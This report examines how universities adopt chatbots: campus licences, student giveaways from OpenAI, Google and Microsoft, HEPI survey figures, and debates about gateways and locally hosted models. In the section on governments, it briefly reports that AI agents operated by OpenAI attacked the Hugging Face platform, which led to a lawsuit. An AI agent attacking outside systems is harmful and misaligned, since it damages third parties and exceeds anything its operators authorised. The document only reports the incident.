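# Universities' AI strategies and the pressure to adopt chatbots in teaching and research

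## How chatbots reached universities and why institutions feel pressed to adopt them

A university's AI strategy is its set of decisions about artificial intelligence in teaching, research and administration. Since late 2022 most of those decisions have concerned chatbots: whether to pay for one, who may use it and for what, and how to teach and examine students who already have one on their phones. The best-known chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its main rivals are Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Some universities have bought access for hundreds of thousands of people at once, others run their own services, and many provide no chatbot and rely on rules about use.

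### What a chatbot is, and why it can do coursework

The chatbots universities are adopting are websites or apps for conversing with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that writes new text in reply to a prompt, which is whatever the user types or uploads. During training, the program predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right one slightly more probable next time. After billions of these steps, the program can continue almost any sort of text, from a lab report to computer code. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. Because a likely continuation is not always true, chatbots sometimes state falsehoods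 fluently, which is usually called hallucination.

Many university assignments, such as essays, problem sheets and programming exercises, give students a short written prompt and ask for a longer written reply, which is the kind of task an LLM handles. Students usually work alone, and the marker judges the text they hand in without having watched them write it. A good essay was decent evidence of understanding as long as writing one took some understanding, but students can now use an LLM to produce one without understanding the subject.

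Students' expectations of how well AI-generated work would be graded vary by subject. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, found that about 42% of UK undergraduates expected AI-generated content to get a good grade in their field. Only 25% of arts and humanities students thought so, while the share among social science students rose from 33% to 41% in a year. These are predictions rather than actual marks, though students know both what their chatbots write and what their lecturers reward.

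### What a university can choose

The simplest way for a university to adopt a chatbot is to buy a campus licence, which means paying a supplier to give students, staff or both a managed version. People sign in through the university, its administrators control the settings, and a negotiated contract replaces the supplier's consumer terms. OpenAI's product of this type is ChatGPT Edu, which the company advertises in *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) as a managed workspace with "enterprise-level privacy, security, and administrative controls".

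A university can also run a gateway, its own website that passes prompts to several suppliers' models or to the university's own. To host a model locally, it downloads an LLM's published weights and runs the model on machines that it or a public body controls. An institution can combine these approaches or switch between them. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a medical campus, ran its own portal, Versa Chat. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Coming to UCSF in Early 2026* (Bengfort) told the portal's roughly 9,000 users that they would move to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. The Versa API, which connects software to the models, would still offer models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

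A university can also provide no chatbot. Students and staff then still use chatbots through personal accounts, free or paid, which they open under the supplier's consumer terms and outside the university's control.

Each of these courses also needs rules on use, because students who have access to a chatbot may not be allowed to use it for a particular assignment. The University of Southern California (USC), a private university in Los Angeles, sent teachers its *Faculty Guidance* for the spring 2026 semester in the same week that it gave them access to ChatGPT Edu. California's two public systems, the University of California (UC) and the larger California State University (CSU), both have system-wide agreements with OpenAI and let each teacher decide whether to allow AI in the course, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) and California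 State University's *CSU AI FAQ*.

In practice, the options overlap, and a university can end up providing a chatbot that nobody there set out to buy. Many universities subscribe to Microsoft Office, which includes a basic version of Copilot, as Stephenson and Armstrong point out. UCLA gave its students Gemini as part of a Google Workspace plan before the whole University of California system signed its latest deal with OpenAI.

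### From bans to system-wide contracts

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. It gained more than 100 million users in two months.
- December 2022 to February 2023: School districts reacted first. Los Angeles blocked the site less than a month after its release, and New York City followed in early January. In February the University of Hong Kong prohibited AI tools in all classes and assessments unless the instructor had agreed in writing, and warned that it would treat breaches as plagiarism.
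- Later in 2023: New York City lifted its ban in May. In August the University of Michigan opened U-M GPT, a chatbot portal of its own, and in the same year Aston University in Birmingham gave all its staff Bing Chat Enterprise, the Microsoft product now called Copilot.
- First half of 2024: Arizona State University became OpenAI's first prominent university partner, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Edu in May. The University of California's *OpenAI* (2024), a procurement notice of 13 June, opened a purchasing agreement to all UC campuses.
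- September 2024: UCLA announced a limited number of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, as its student newspaper reported in Daily Bruin's *UCLA to become first California university to offer ChatGPT Enterprise accounts* (2024).
- February 2025: CSU began giving ChatGPT Edu to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff on what were then 23 campuses. Campus Technology's *California State University Launches Systemwide ChatGPT Edu Deployment* (2025) carried OpenAI's statement that no organisation anywhere had a larger deployment.
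- December 2025: USC (2025) promised ChatGPT Edu to every active student and employee in 2026.
- May 2026: The University of Maine System signed a two-year contract for ChatGPT Edu, according to Turman (2026), in *UMaine goes all in on AI amid upcoming layoffs and tech fears*.
- Mid-2026: CSU renewed for three years and raised the ceiling from 500,000 to 675,000 users, as the Los Angeles public newsroom LAist reported in *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. Students may now keep their accounts for up to a year after graduating.
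- November 2026: UC announced a new system-wide agreement with OpenAI, running for one year from 1 December.

The list leans towards California and OpenAI because the largest public contracts are there. It also doesn't show how few students had an official tool for most of this period.

### Use ran ahead of provision

HEPI has asked UK undergraduates similar questions three times, so its survey gives the clearest view of that gap. For the 2026 edition, the polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

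| Share of UK undergraduates who said they | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| used AI in at least one way | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| used generative AI to prepare assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| put AI-generated text straight into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| thought their university should provide AI tools | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| had a university that provided AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |

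The 95% in the first row could include students who never opened a chatbot, because the question covered any purpose, including work and hobbies, and its examples ranged from ChatGPT to Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. The most direct item, generating text with a tool such as ChatGPT, stood at 56%, down from 64% a year earlier, and Stephenson and Armstrong could not explain the drop. The second row is better evidence of chatbot use because its question defined generative AI by reference to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Nearly everyone said yes to that question too, though most meant something short of ghost-writing. 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain a concept, and 49% had used one to summarise an article.

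The admissions service UCAS ran the 2024 poll and Savanta ran the later two, so the change of pollster may explain part of the big jump between the first two editions. The rise from 92% to 95% is within the margin of error. The survey is still strong evidence that use was already close to its ceiling by the 2025 edition.

Kortext, which sells digital textbooks and study software, has sponsored the survey since it began. The questionnaire uses Kortext as its example of a tool for summarising and quizzing textbooks. The report recommends that universities give students the AI tools that their courses make necessary or advantageous, and supplying such tools is Kortext's business. The sponsorship is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, which a separate polling firm collected.

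The 38% figure may be too high or too low. When Savanta asked which tools the university provided, the most common answer was ChatGPT, but some of those students may have meant only that their university let them use the free version. Other students may have Copilot through an Office subscription without knowing it. Still, 55% said their university provided no tools, while 94% were using AI for assessed work.

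When universities explain why they bought a chatbot, they most often cite this existing use. UC says in its published answers to questions about its November 2026 deal that people across the system already use AI, and that the agreement lets them do so on terms UC negotiated. CSU makes a similar argument from its own survey, which found that more than half of students, about six in ten teaching staff and nearly two-thirds of other staff used AI regularly. ChatGPT was the most common tool among students and teachers. CSU adds that some campuses and people had been able to get tools that others could not.

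AI use is uneven among students in Britain too. Among those from households where the main earner has a professional, managerial or clerical job, 59% had used AI to generate text, against 51% of those from manual-worker or unemployed households. Stephenson and Armstrong doubt that cost is always the barrier, because ChatGPT has a free version. If habit or confidence explains the gap, a licence on its own would do little to close it. Their top recommendation is training for new students.

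Widespread student use does not show that a university must supply a chatbot. Nearly all students use chatbots while provision stands at 38%, so students did not need their university to start. A university that buys one has to argue further that the official version is safer or fairer, or that students learn to use it better. But with use this common, universities would find it very hard to ignore the question.

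### Suppliers go to students directly

Chatbot companies sell to universities and also give their products directly to individual students, mostly through temporary offers. In spring 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month consumer plan, free to students in the United States and Canada through the end of May, in time for final exams, as The Express Tribune's *CEO Sam Altman announces free premium ChatGPT for college students* (2025) noted. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*, the 2026 version gave American students four free months if they signed up by 31 October. Students prove enrolment through a verification company, enter a payment method and pay $20 a month from the fifth month unless they cancel. OpenAI's *Issue 5* (2026), a newsletter for educators, pitched the offer at students who "don't have ChatGPT EDU provided by their campus".

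Google's offer lasts longer. In *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us*, Shen (2026) announced on 19 August that eligible students in the United States could have a free year of Google AI Pro, which otherwise costs $19.99 a month, and that students in more than 140 other markets could have the smaller Google AI Plus plan. The offer is open until 31 December 2026, and Google was still advertising it on *Gemini for Students* in early December. This offer also requires payment details at sign-up, and Google starts charging after twelve months. The Next Web's *Google is giving college students a free year of AI Pro* reports that the technology site Engadget saw the giveaway as an attempt to expand Gemini's user base, and the automatic renewal fits that interpretation.

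Microsoft has put its chatbot, Copilot, inside software that students already know. In September 2025 it offered every college student in the United States, including those at community colleges, a free year of Word, Excel and its other Office programs with Copilot built in (*New White House commitments empower teachers, students, and job seekers*, 2025). In January 2026 it followed with twelve free months of a higher plan, Microsoft 365 Premium, together with a subscription to the paid version of LinkedIn, its careers site. By April the free year came with the purchase of a new Windows computer (*Introducing the ultimate college bundle*, 2026).

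Two of the companies also pay students to promote AI on campus. Anthropic pays its ambassadors $3,600, according to its *Supporting student builders*, and students anywhere in the world may apply. OpenAI recruits undergraduate "Campus Leads" in eight countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Japan. They work in pairs for four to six hours a week between August 2026 and June 2027, and run four workshops a semester, a weekly working session and an end-of-semester showcase. They receive a stipend, event money, a ChatGPT subscription and the chance of a visit to headquarters. The listed qualifications include loving ChatGPT, and Campus Leads may not hold a similar post with a competing company. Eligibility depends on the country where the student studies, not on whether the university is a customer, so OpenAI's workshops can take place at universities that have bought nothing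 from the company.

AI companies also make offers to staff and institutions. OpenAI gives eligible academic researchers twelve months of free access at the level of its expensive Pro plan. Its new agreement with UC includes online courses, workshops for employees and help for career centres that teach students to use AI in job applications. Volume discounts are another major incentive. CSU lists price among its reasons for renewing, since the nearest competing bid was five times as high per user.

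OpenAI also argues that a free account is not enough. It says that more than 200 million people aged 18 to 24 use ChatGPT every week, but that even advanced student users draw on the tool's capabilities 90–99% less than its heaviest users do. It calls this gap a "capability overhang" and says that students with ChatGPT Edu develop more advanced patterns of use than people on free accounts. These figures come from the company selling the product, and they measure how people use it, not what they learn. They also do not separate the effect of the licence from the kind of student who takes it up. Universities that buy ChatGPT Edu often add training, which alone could produce the difference.

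Offers like these put pressure on universities because students get used to a product before administrators have compared the alternatives. When the offers lapse, students must either pay or ask why their university does not. CSU put continuity second among its criteria for renewing its campus licence, after data privacy, because students and staff were already using ChatGPT in their work and would have had to start again with a new service. The licence had made switching harder for CSU, as a free year does for a student.

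### Employers and governments

CSU says it bought ChatGPT to prepare students for work. It cites more than 100,000 job advertisements in California in 2024 that involved AI, more than in any other state, and it set up an AI Workforce Acceleration Board alongside the ChatGPT contract. According to EdScoop (2025), a news site on education technology, the board includes representatives of California technology companies, the university and the governor's office. Technology companies hire graduates, so their advice about which skills graduates need is useful, but many of them also sell AI, so it is not impartial.

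In HEPI's poll, 68% of students agreed that understanding generative AI and using it well is essential to thrive in today's world, while 48% felt that their lecturers were helping them build such skills for a career. Between 23% and 38% of students with paid jobs, depending on hours worked, said they used AI to get better at it, compared with 19% of students without a job. Students with jobs may have met demand for these skills at work, but it could equally be that ambitious students are more likely both to have a job and to practise using AI.

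Evidence about what employers want is mixed. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament's upper house, reviewed it in October. Some analyses found sharp falls in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI, but others found similar falls in less exposed ones, and the briefing attributes the general decline mainly to the wider economy and to adjustment after the pandemic. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the most exposed entry-level jobs were starting to require abilities once expected of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic thinking, and its list did not include skill with a chatbot. Some experts in the briefing argue that deep subject knowledge will matter more, because a person needs it to question what an AI produces. A university could accept all of this and decide to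 teach AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools, judge their output and know their limits, without buying everyone a chatbot account.

Governments have mostly pushed universities to adopt AI, though they have seldom required it. The British government's white paper on post-16 education, published under Keir Starmer, encouraged universities to teach AI literacy and to take advantage of AI's benefits for teaching. It also acknowledged risks to learning and promised to support a review by the Office for Students, England's university regulator, of whether AI endangers the integrity of degrees. On 22 October 2026 the regulator said it would publish its findings "shortly".

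In the United States, the push has come through companies. Microsoft presented its free year for students as a commitment to the White House, so the announcement served both the government's skills policy and the company's growth. OpenAI makes agreements with governments through its Education for Countries programme. It says that ChatGPT Edu reaches more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia, and that the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying the results over time.

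Different parts of one government can also act in conflicting ways. California's governor has representatives on CSU's workforce board. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after AI agents that the company operated attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. He alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public by failing to secure its AI models. Three days later UC announced its new agreement with OpenAI.

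### Rival universities

Universities compete for students, staff and reputation, and their announcements about AI reflect this. UCLA's 2024 announcement called its licence "a first for California higher ed" and a step towards the forefront of artificial intelligence. Five months later CSU became the first American university to cover a whole system with its licence. USC, a few miles from UCLA, chose OpenAI like the other two and gave its "intention to lead in the responsible use of AI" as one reason for the adoption.

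Some universities are probably copying one another, but the dates alone cannot prove it. Universities in one state hear from the same sales team at about the same time, and the official reasons they give are privacy and equal access, never what neighbouring universities have done. Shared purchasing also explains part of the pattern. UCLA negotiated its contract with help from UC's central office, and its announcement said that the agreement would pave the way for other UC campuses. Once one campus has done the legal work, the next can buy with far less effort.

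British data show a similar movement among institutions that watch one another closely. In the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive universities, the share of students who felt their institution encouraged them to use AI rose from 26% to 39% in one year. At other universities founded before 1992, it rose from 26% to 30%. The poll measures students' perceptions and its subgroups are small, but Stephenson and Armstrong consider the 13-point rise large enough to be significant.

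Newer competitors have gone further than any of these. In 2026 the London School of Innovation began offering master's degrees in which AI tutors do most of the teaching. Its director of education argues that this suits students better than lectures do and frees staff for one-to-one sessions.

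## The case for licensing one chatbot for everyone

University leaders who license one chatbot for everyone argue that a single managed chatbot is better than the thousands of unmanaged personal accounts people would otherwise keep using. Even someone who wishes chatbots had never reached universities could accept that argument.

### The argument, step by step

The case for a single licence starts from the fact that many students and staff already use AI tools. California State University's *Reimagining AI in Higher Education* reports that 95% of the more than 94,000 people who answered a September 2025 survey had used at least one. The university had invited all its students and staff to take part, but fewer than one in five replied. The figure also partly reflects the licence itself, because the university had already been giving out ChatGPT for seven months. HEPI, however, found similar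 rates among British undergraduates, most of whom said they had no official tool. Existing use also helps decide which product to buy. The University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available*, which announced a three-year contract with OpenAI, says ChatGPT was already the AI tool that most people there had adopted for themselves, apart from some clinical and research settings.

Another argument for a single licence is fairness. Some students pay for better versions and others can't or don't, and California State University says that giving everyone the same tool "prevents the creation of a two-tiered system". A UC spokesperson made the same point to Daily Bruin about its November 2026 deal, which is meant to help students regardless of what they can afford. The University of Kent's March 2026 announcement of ChatGPT Edu for all staff and students put fairness in its headline (Seling's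 *Kent levels the digital playing field with campus-wide ChatGPT Edu access*). Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, lists unequal access to premium tools among the worries that students raise.

A licence narrows this gap. CU Boulder, one of the University of Colorado's four campuses, expects its basic accounts to match the features and limits of ChatGPT Plus, except for the more advanced tools Codex (for programming) and ChatGPT Work. But heavy use may cost extra, and students who can afford a more expensive personal plan will still have better access than their classmates.

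Universities also lose control of data that people enter into personal accounts. Colorado bans using personal ChatGPT accounts with any university information, and staff will find that rule easier to follow if they have an approved chatbot. Van Williams, UC's chief information officer, also gave data protection as a reason for the university's agreement, although the protection depends on the contract's terms and on what people type.

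Another argument for a licence is that it prepares students for work. Colorado's leaders say that to develop a workforce for today's economy, "this tool must be part of our educational approach". Freya Johnston, Oxford's pro-vice-chancellor for education, expects ChatGPT Edu to build "rigorous academic skills and digital literacy". A law and commerce student at UNSW Sydney said that all three firms where he had interned were using AI (UNSW Sydney, 2024). *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 Australian university students, commissioned by OpenAI, 61% believed AI skills would be essential in their chosen career. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Edu, so it has an interest in that result, and students are not especially well placed to forecast what employers will want.

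Finally, one contract gives the university bargaining power. Colorado pays $2 million a year for 100,000 users, or about $20 each, the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. UC Davis, buying for its own faculty and staff, was paying $144 a year per licence even after a 40% cut (UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*). I would not attribute the whole difference to size, because the two deals may have different usage limits and a licence for everyone includes many people who rarely log in.

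With a single product, lecturers can also set exercises that need a chatbot without asking anyone to pay, and trainers only have to teach one tool. In *CSU went all-in on AI*, Farzan (2026) contrasted CSU with UC, which had no system-wide product or mandatory AI protocols in September 2026. Students and faculty at UC described AI use as "all over the place". Buying one product would fix only part of that. Individual teachers at CSU, Colorado and UC still decide whether students may use AI in their courses, so students with identical accounts can face opposite rules.

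Suppliers also make a more ambitious claim, that the chatbot will teach. Leah Belsky of OpenAI told Fortune that CSU students could use ChatGPT as a "virtual tutor" that explains material and gives feedback. The arguments about fairness and data could hold without this claim, as long as chatbots don't make students learn less.

Researchers can test nearly all of these premises. They can find out how many people use chatbots, whether the paid versions give students an advantage, what happens to the data, how much buying in volume lowers the price and whether a shared tool changes teaching. They can also study the job market, though only after the students have graduated. The one premise they can't test is that a university ought to supply whatever gives richer students an advantage. Universities follow that principle with library books but mostly not with laptops, so people who agree on all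 the facts could still disagree about the licence.

### What people get in a campus chatbot

CSU, Colorado, Oxford and UNSW chose ChatGPT Edu. Colorado students must first complete a training course, which takes 30 minutes at Boulder. They then sign in with a university email address to a workspace that only their campus can use. The university has five workspaces, one for each campus and one for the central office. Users get data analysis, web browsing and file uploads, with much higher message limits than the free version, according to OpenAI.

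The main addition for teaching is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose, for example by adding standing instructions and reference files. A lecturer could load the course handbook into one and let students ask it questions. Colorado's users can share custom GPTs only within their own workspace. Oxford students started with a limited number that other members of the university had built for specific research tasks, according to *Oxford University first in UK to offer ChatGPT-5 to all its members* in the student newspaper Cherwell.

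Accounts usually end when people leave the university. Colorado's users can't transfer their chat history to a personal account, though they can copy out individual chats, or ask ChatGPT for a summary of past conversations and paste it into a new account. This weakens the argument about jobs, because graduates lose the tool as they start work. CSU delays that loss by giving graduates an extra year of access.

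Administrators can connect the chatbot to the university's sign-on system, create and remove accounts automatically from its directory, and assign permissions by role, known as role-based access control (RBAC). OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu* recommends letting faculty run web searches, use Codex and publish custom GPTs to the workspace, but limiting public sharing to people who have completed campus training. Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Outlook, Google Drive and Microsoft Teams, are optional. Boulder left them off at launch so that its security staff could assess them. Boulder also tells people not to enter highly confidential data such as health records.

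Colorado says it will collect "basic use statistics" and publish them only as totals, but the data identify individuals. Boulder's published list of the data it collects includes each user's name, email address, department, last active day, number of messages, rank by number of messages and credits used. The data cover a rolling 90 days. Staff can't read conversations except for legal or compliance reasons, but an administrator could see that a named lecturer had never opened the chatbot, or that a named student was its fifth-heaviest user. Boulder says it uses the data to understand adoption and fix faults.

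More of the selling points of Anthropic's rival product, Claude for Education, concern teaching. Its Learning mode responds to a problem with questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" instead of an immediate solution, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Education* (2025). OpenAI and Google added comparable modes to their own chatbots in the summer of 2025. Students can also open Claude inside Canvas, the website where many universities keep their course materials. Anthropic requires formal approval when a university asks for data and by default limits what administrators can export themselves.

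Universities usually get Google's Gemini as part of a larger package. At UCLA, the same plan also gave students more access to Gemini Notebook, a research tool. A university that already pays for Google's email and documents can therefore offer a chatbot without running a separate competition to choose one. This is convenient, but the university gives up the chance to bargain as CSU and Colorado did.

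### UNSW and Oxford

UNSW expanded its use of ChatGPT in stages. In December 2024 it announced a pilot with 500 participants as part of a strategy to turn students and staff into "AI-natives". The trial grew to about 800 staff and a few groups of students over ten months. In September 2025 the university bought 10,000 licences for its permanent and fixed-term staff, who could choose whether to take one (Templeton and Holman, 2025, *UNSW Sydney inks Australia's biggest ChatGPT Edu deal with OpenAI*). A year later it extended access to 80,000 students and staff, and planned to build Codex and the basics of generative AI into courses.

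The pilot is good evidence that people would use a licence, but weak evidence that they would benefit from it. Almost all participants (98%) wanted to keep their access. In one course, 115 students had more than 41,000 interactions with the chatbot in ten weeks, about 36 a week each, and students reported feeling more comfortable with generative AI by the end of term. Staff built a virtual chief executive for role-play, assistants that answered questions about a course, and artificial datasets for practice. But people given a free tool usually want to keep it, and none of the published outcomes measures whether students learned more or staff saved time.

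After a year-long pilot with around 750 academics, research students and professional staff, Oxford announced in September 2025 that all staff and students would get ChatGPT Edu, the first such offer at a British university. In the university's *Oxford becomes first UK university to offer ChatGPT Edu* (2025), Anne Trefethen, its pro-vice-chancellor for digital, gave existing use, research breakthroughs, more efficient administration and personalised study as reasons. The university also set up an AI Competency Centre for support and advice, and a governance group to oversee new tools.

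Oxford gives its members access to more than one chatbot. They can also sign in to Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Google's notebook tool, according to the university's *Generative AI at Oxford*. Offering several tools gives people more choice and makes the university less dependent on one company, but it weakens the argument that a shared chatbot provides a common basis for teaching. CSU, the largest buyer, also describes its long-term strategy as "multi-vendor", so it seems to regard one chatbot for everyone as a starting point.

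Besides buying ChatGPT, Oxford planned a research programme, jointly funded with OpenAI, on the effects of generative AI on society. Under the same partnership, it was testing AI on the digitisation of the Bodleian Libraries' collections. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, is an Oxford graduate who sat on the advisory board of its school of government. These ties don't show that ChatGPT was the wrong choice, but they may make it harder for the university to decline to renew the contract.

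Other Australian universities have followed UNSW. iTnews' *University of Sydney to roll out ChatGPT Edu to students* reported a similar extension at Sydney, and OpenAI's *Australian universities are creating AI-native graduates*, published in November 2026, also names La Trobe and Adelaide as partners.

### The Universities UK roadmap and Carrigan's objection

In September 2026 Universities UK, which represents the heads of British universities, made access for everyone a national aim. Its Future Jobs Roadmap, written after conversations with around 200 employers, business groups and universities, is backed by the education company Pearson and the British Chambers of Commerce. It commits universities to making AI tools accessible to every undergraduate and to having an "AI trailblazer" among the teaching staff of every course. Jisc and Universities UK are to negotiate affordable agreements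 for the whole sector, which extends the argument about bargaining power from a single campus to the whole country.

The roadmap argues that AI is reshaping graduate jobs more than replacing them, and that employers want people who can think critically about its output. It acknowledges the rise in provision that HEPI's polls recorded, but warns of a gap between students with and without the latest tools. It doesn't require each university to buy one product, so a basic Copilot account might be enough to comply. Northumbria University (2026) already says it meets the aim. Universities UK set dates for its target on work-based learning, half of undergraduates by 2030 and all by 2035, but none for its AI commitments.

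Mark Carrigan, a British sociologist who writes about universities and technology, thinks the roadmap is "pretty reasonable" on its own terms but objects to those terms. In *Buying enterprise AI is not a magic wand*, Carrigan (2026) asks whether there is any evidence that cost keeps students from using up-to-date AI at all. He thinks almost everyone has some access, and that the inequality is between students with unrestricted use of the best models and those on free versions. Removing it would mean paying for unrestricted use for everyone, which he expects could overwhelm IT budgets as suppliers change their prices.

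His larger objection is that if universities describe the problem as restricted access, they can appear to solve it with a purchase and overlook the slow work of teaching people to use AI well. He fears that a licence could even set universities back by polarising staff and students and drawing money and energy away from teaching.

Dirk Schaefer, a pro-vice-chancellor at the University of Leicester, has the best reply, partly because he concedes that access is not enough. Leicester is giving all its students and staff Microsoft 365 Copilot and training, yet Schaefer writes in *Levelling up in the age of AI* (2026) that "access alone is not the solution" and that the real work is in curricula, assessment and students' confidence. He still calls universal access "a critical foundation", because without it only some students would get the chance to develop those abilities. HEPI's *Capabilities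 for a human AI world* (2026) also calls for equal access, along with training and practical governance. Even Pearson, one of the roadmap's backers, accepts in its *AI Readiness Report 2026* that "access to AI tools does not equal applied readiness".

Both sides agree that a licence isn't enough, but they disagree about whether it has to come first and whether buying one makes the other necessary steps more or less likely. Free versions may be good enough for many classroom exercises, which supports Carrigan's argument, but a lecturer can't plan a term's work around a tool whose free messages might run out halfway through a seminar. The worry about budgets applies most to unlimited access, and the licences universities have bought come with limits, which keep the bill down but leave part of the inequality in place.

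A fair test of Carrigan's larger worry is how much universities spend on teaching alongside the licence. Colorado promises grants for staff who want to try the tool in their scholarly and creative work. CSU has trained thousands of faculty, and its 2025 competition for teaching projects drew more than 400 proposals and funded 63. A licence can therefore come with money for teaching, though CSU left most of the proposals unfunded.

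## The case for university-run gateways and locally hosted models

One can support giving every student a good chatbot but oppose buying them all the same one. On this view, a university should run its own gateway and treat the models behind it as replaceable.

### The lock-in argument

Tom Smith's *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In* (2026) describes how a university becomes dependent on an AI platform it buys. Staff build their routines around the platform, students learn through it, people make custom assistants inside it, and the university connects it to its other systems. Later, AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, may start acting across those systems. Each addition makes the platform more useful and harder to leave. After a few years, the university can't change supplier without rebuilding everything people have made on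 the platform.

Smith thinks managed versions of commercial models can offer better privacy and more equal access than personal accounts. Smith proposes that the university should control a layer above the model, with one set of rules on identity, data and privacy, and swap the models underneath as prices and quality change. Smith's example is UNSW, which is developing an environment with several models alongside its ChatGPT contract. At a UNESCO meeting in September 2026, education ministers similarly called for portable data and favoured open-source systems.

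CSU renewed with OpenAI partly for continuity. That fits this argument but doesn't prove it, since CSU might have renewed on price alone.

Smith also worries that software can take over decisions without anyone having agreed to it. If a system flags students at risk of dropping out and staff accept nearly every flag, the flags in practice determine who gets attention. A gateway helps less with this problem, since staff could defer just as readily to a system their own university had built.

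### Research, data and independence

Researchers who depend on one supplier may have to repeat their experiments if the company changes or withdraws a model halfway through a project. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its account of a workshop for more than 80 people, mostly from Dutch academic and computing organisations. A model stored on the university's own disks stays the same until someone replaces it.

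Some research also requires access to a model's internals. According to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), the research group EleutherAI built its own models from scratch to study how to prevent a model from giving users instructions for biological weapons, because companies keep their most capable models closed. Most academics who use an LLM to sort interview transcripts never need to see its weights, so this need supports a specialist service more than a campus chatbot.

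More people care about control of data. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam runs the Nebula platform so that researchers don't have to send sensitive data to outside companies. A gateway that only passes prompts to commercial suppliers can't offer this protection, and the university still has to negotiate and check a contract with each supplier.

In Europe the case is also political. In June 2026 Dutch universities and their government signed a memorandum on reducing dependence on a few technology companies, most of them outside Europe (IO+, *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy*, 2026). The Dutch government had already put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a language model that the research institute TNO developed with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The model was ready for use in February 2026, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready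 for use* (2026).

### How a prompt travels through a gateway

The University of California, San Diego, publishes an unusually full description of its system. Its chatbot went from 400 test users to 37,000 staff and student employees in six months, according to Government Technology's *Meet TritonGPT*. A prompt goes through these steps:

1. **Sign-in.** The user logs in with a campus account. The person's role determines which assistants appear, as UC San Diego's *TritonGPT* explains.
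2. **Data class.** The University of California sorts information into four protection levels, from P1 (public) to P4 (such as health records and Social Security numbers). TritonGPT may receive anything up to P3, which includes student records. The gateway doesn't make this judgement. UC San Diego's *Responsible AI, Privacy and Hosting* leaves the classification to the person or office responsible for the information.
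3. **Routing.** The gateway sends the request to an approved model, adding the user's files or campus documents if the task needs them. The model may run in the cloud at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or it may be an open model at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. On the local route, neither the prompt nor the reply leaves the university's environment.
4. **Logging.** TritonGPT keeps interaction records for 90 days and then deletes them.
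5. **Metering.** Suppliers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. For software that connects to the gateway directly, UC San Diego's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out who pays. Administrative staff use local models free, but their departments pay for cloud models from the first token. Research projects pay for both. Anyone who wants cloud access must name a budget owner and a spending limit.
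6. **Reply.** The answer returns to the chat window, where the user is supposed to check it.

The university can change the model in step 3 without changing the rest, which is the attraction for someone who shares Smith's worry. Metering can also work at a small scale. The University of Arizona's gateway, in a pilot since May 2024, issues access keys automatically and manages budgets for courses on AI, according to *AI-VERDE* (2025).

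A gateway protects only the data that stays inside it. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's gateway lets people switch between suppliers mid-conversation, but the university allows only public information in the gateway's plugins, such as web search, because some send data to other providers.

### What it takes to host a model

A university that hosts its own model must choose one with open weights, and it needs graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold them. A model with 70 billion weights, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 35 gigabytes (GB). In practice it needs a GPU with at least 40 GB of memory, according to *Providing On-Prem GenAI Inference Services to a Campus Community*, a paper by Rodenbeck, Gough and colleagues on two services at Purdue University.

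Purdue opened both services in autumn 2024, using free open-source software for the chat window and for running the models. Each has two GPUs with 96 GB of memory. The hardware cost roughly $100,000, and the two services together had more than 1,000 users, about 40% of them active in any month. Rodenbeck and colleagues contrast this with other universities' multi-million-dollar contracts, but the comparison is too favourable to Purdue because it leaves out staff and electricity. The hardware alone cost about $100 per user, which is more than many large buyers pay for a year's licence. Purdue's machines will last several years, though, and probably had spare capacity.

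The load on a locally hosted model depends more on what users do than on how many there are. Nebula's two GPUs have been enough because no more than about 35 people have used it at once. Agents need more capacity, since one user's agent can call a model repeatedly. Blablador, a German service at the Jülich research centre, had to limit how often users could send requests once agents became common, and SURF reported a similar experience. The evidence that modest hardware is enough comes mostly from chat use, so it may not hold for long.

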